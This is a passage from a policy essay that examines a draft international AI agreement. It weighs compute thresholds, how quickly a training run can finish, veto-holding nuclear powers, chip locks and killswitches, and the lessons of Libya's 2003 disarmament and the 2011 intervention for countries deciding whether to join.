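The limit can also change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall to a third each year. After three years the same result would take one twenty-seventh as many, so a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² to provide the same protection. Their draft bans much of the research that drives this trend, and lets the head of the technical body change the limits at once when delay would be a security risk. Such a change lasts thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. That is sensible for regulation, but if the limit also triggers force, a state that agreed to one limit in the first year could become a legitimate target in the third under a limit it never voted on. A careful drafter would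 let the technical body lower the limit for inspections but require every member's consent to lower it for force.

### Speed

In 2011 the Council took nineteen days to move from imposing sanctions on Libya to authorizing force. Some AI training runs would finish much sooner than that. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100 chips would need about a week for 10²² operations. At the same rate, a hidden group of sixteen would need nearly two years to reach 10²⁴. If the chips worked together perfectly, 1,600 would need a week and 16,000 about 17 hours.

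The draft's dispute procedure gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A government with 16,000 chips could exceed the limit, finish the run and still reply on time. A much larger run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same chips about ten weeks, so the procedure could work in time if somebody noticed the run early enough.

One remedy is to act before training starts, when the chips arrive at an undeclared site, because assembling thousands of chips takes longer than training with them. The redrafted clause therefore covers a site that is "equipped and preparing" to train. But somebody must then judge what a government is about to do, which was also the difficulty with paragraph 4 of Resolution 1973. A later trigger would rest on firmer facts but might come too late, and drafters cannot remove that conflict by choosing a better numerical threshold.

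The need to act quickly also strengthens the case for advance authorization. Haste is one reason Russia's and China's questions went unanswered in March 2011. If governments settled the limits years earlier, they would have to decide only the facts during a crisis. The emergency exception in Article XII gives up some of this advantage because it lets a state skip sanctions and diplomacy when time is short, and a state could nearly always claim that about a training run.

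### Targets with vetoes and nuclear weapons

Libya had few allies, a weak army and no nuclear weapons. The United States and China are the countries closest to building superintelligence. Either could veto a Council resolution against itself, and would almost certainly veto any clause that might one day apply to it. Bombing a data centre in either country would risk nuclear war.

Scher and colleagues designed their agreement around this fact. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, need consensus on the Executive Council, so each of the two leading powers could block one on its own territory. For reassurance, the two powers are supposed to rely mainly on their own intelligence services and on inspectors from both countries at declared sites. Between Washington and Beijing, Article XII would therefore work much like the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues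 describe, but within a treaty. In practice it would authorize force only against weaker countries, whose governments would notice that the two powers most able to build superintelligence had written a rule permitting attacks on everybody else.

The Libyan lesson about limits applies fully to those countries. For the two powers, the snapback procedure is a more useful model. Scher and colleagues mention, outside their main draft, that countries could make new AI chips with locks that stop them from working unless several governments regularly renew their approval, just as sanctions on Iran returned unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. One government could then stop another's dangerous project within hours by withholding its approval, without a military strike. They also list a mutual "killswitch" that would let the two countries permanently shut off each other's large clusters.

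These devices would raise the same dispute about purpose. A government that could switch off a rival's computing could do so during a trade war or a crisis over Taiwan and call it a safety measure. The power to shut down chips would need an agreed judge and a ban on wider aims just as much as a clause on air strikes would. An improper shutdown would be easier to reverse than a bombing, unless it was permanent. Older chips without locks would remain a problem for years.

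### What Libya's disarmament taught North Korea

In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. He let inspectors in, and American aircraft flew nuclear equipment out of the country. The United States lifted most of its sanctions and later restored full diplomatic relations. Libya had been far from building a nuclear weapon, and most of the centrifuges it had bought to enrich uranium were not yet working. Even so, the American and British governments held Libya up as an example to other countries.

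Just over seven years later, the same two governments helped lead the bombing. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the Americans had coaxed Libya into disarming with promises of better relations and then attacked it. North Korea repeated the point in January 2016, after its fourth nuclear test, naming Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein. In 2018 John Bolton, the American national security adviser, proposed Libya's disarmament as a model for North Korea, and Pyongyang's furious reaction helped cause the temporary cancellation of a summit between Trump and Kim Jong Un.

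These statements do not prove that Libya changed North Korean policy. North Korea had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so by 2011 it was very unlikely to disarm whatever happened to Gaddafi. As with Churkin's speeches on Syria, Libya gave North Korea a respectable reason for a choice it had other motives to make. It is also uncertain whether Gaddafi could have built a weapon by 2011 if he had kept the programme. But the North Korean argument can persuade other governments even if it does not explain North Korea's own decisions. Any government asked to surrender a source of power can see that Gaddafi did so, and that the agreement did not protect him when Libyans rose against him.

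Countries joining an AI agreement would have to make a similar surrender. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting reluctant countries with benefits "such as security and access to AI infrastructure". A leader considering that offer would want to know whether a coalition with inspectors in his data centres, and written permission to attack those centres, might later find a reason to go further. His advisers could cite Libya without exaggerating. A bar on regime change would therefore matter as much to the countries giving up their projects as to doubtful members of the Security Council, and an ambiguous bar would do little to reassure those countries.

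Under the Libyan bargain, Libya's equipment left the country, whereas members of the agreement in the MIRI draft would keep their chips at home, under monitoring, and could go on using them for permitted work. A government that believed the coalition had broken its promises could therefore still expel the inspectors, and the other members would have to weigh that before widening any attack. A country that leaves lawfully loses this protection. During its year's notice, it must hand over its large groups of chips or make them permanently unusable, and it remains open to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues want this because a departing member could otherwise race to build superintelligence, but a government that remembers 2011 may see it as a reason not to join.
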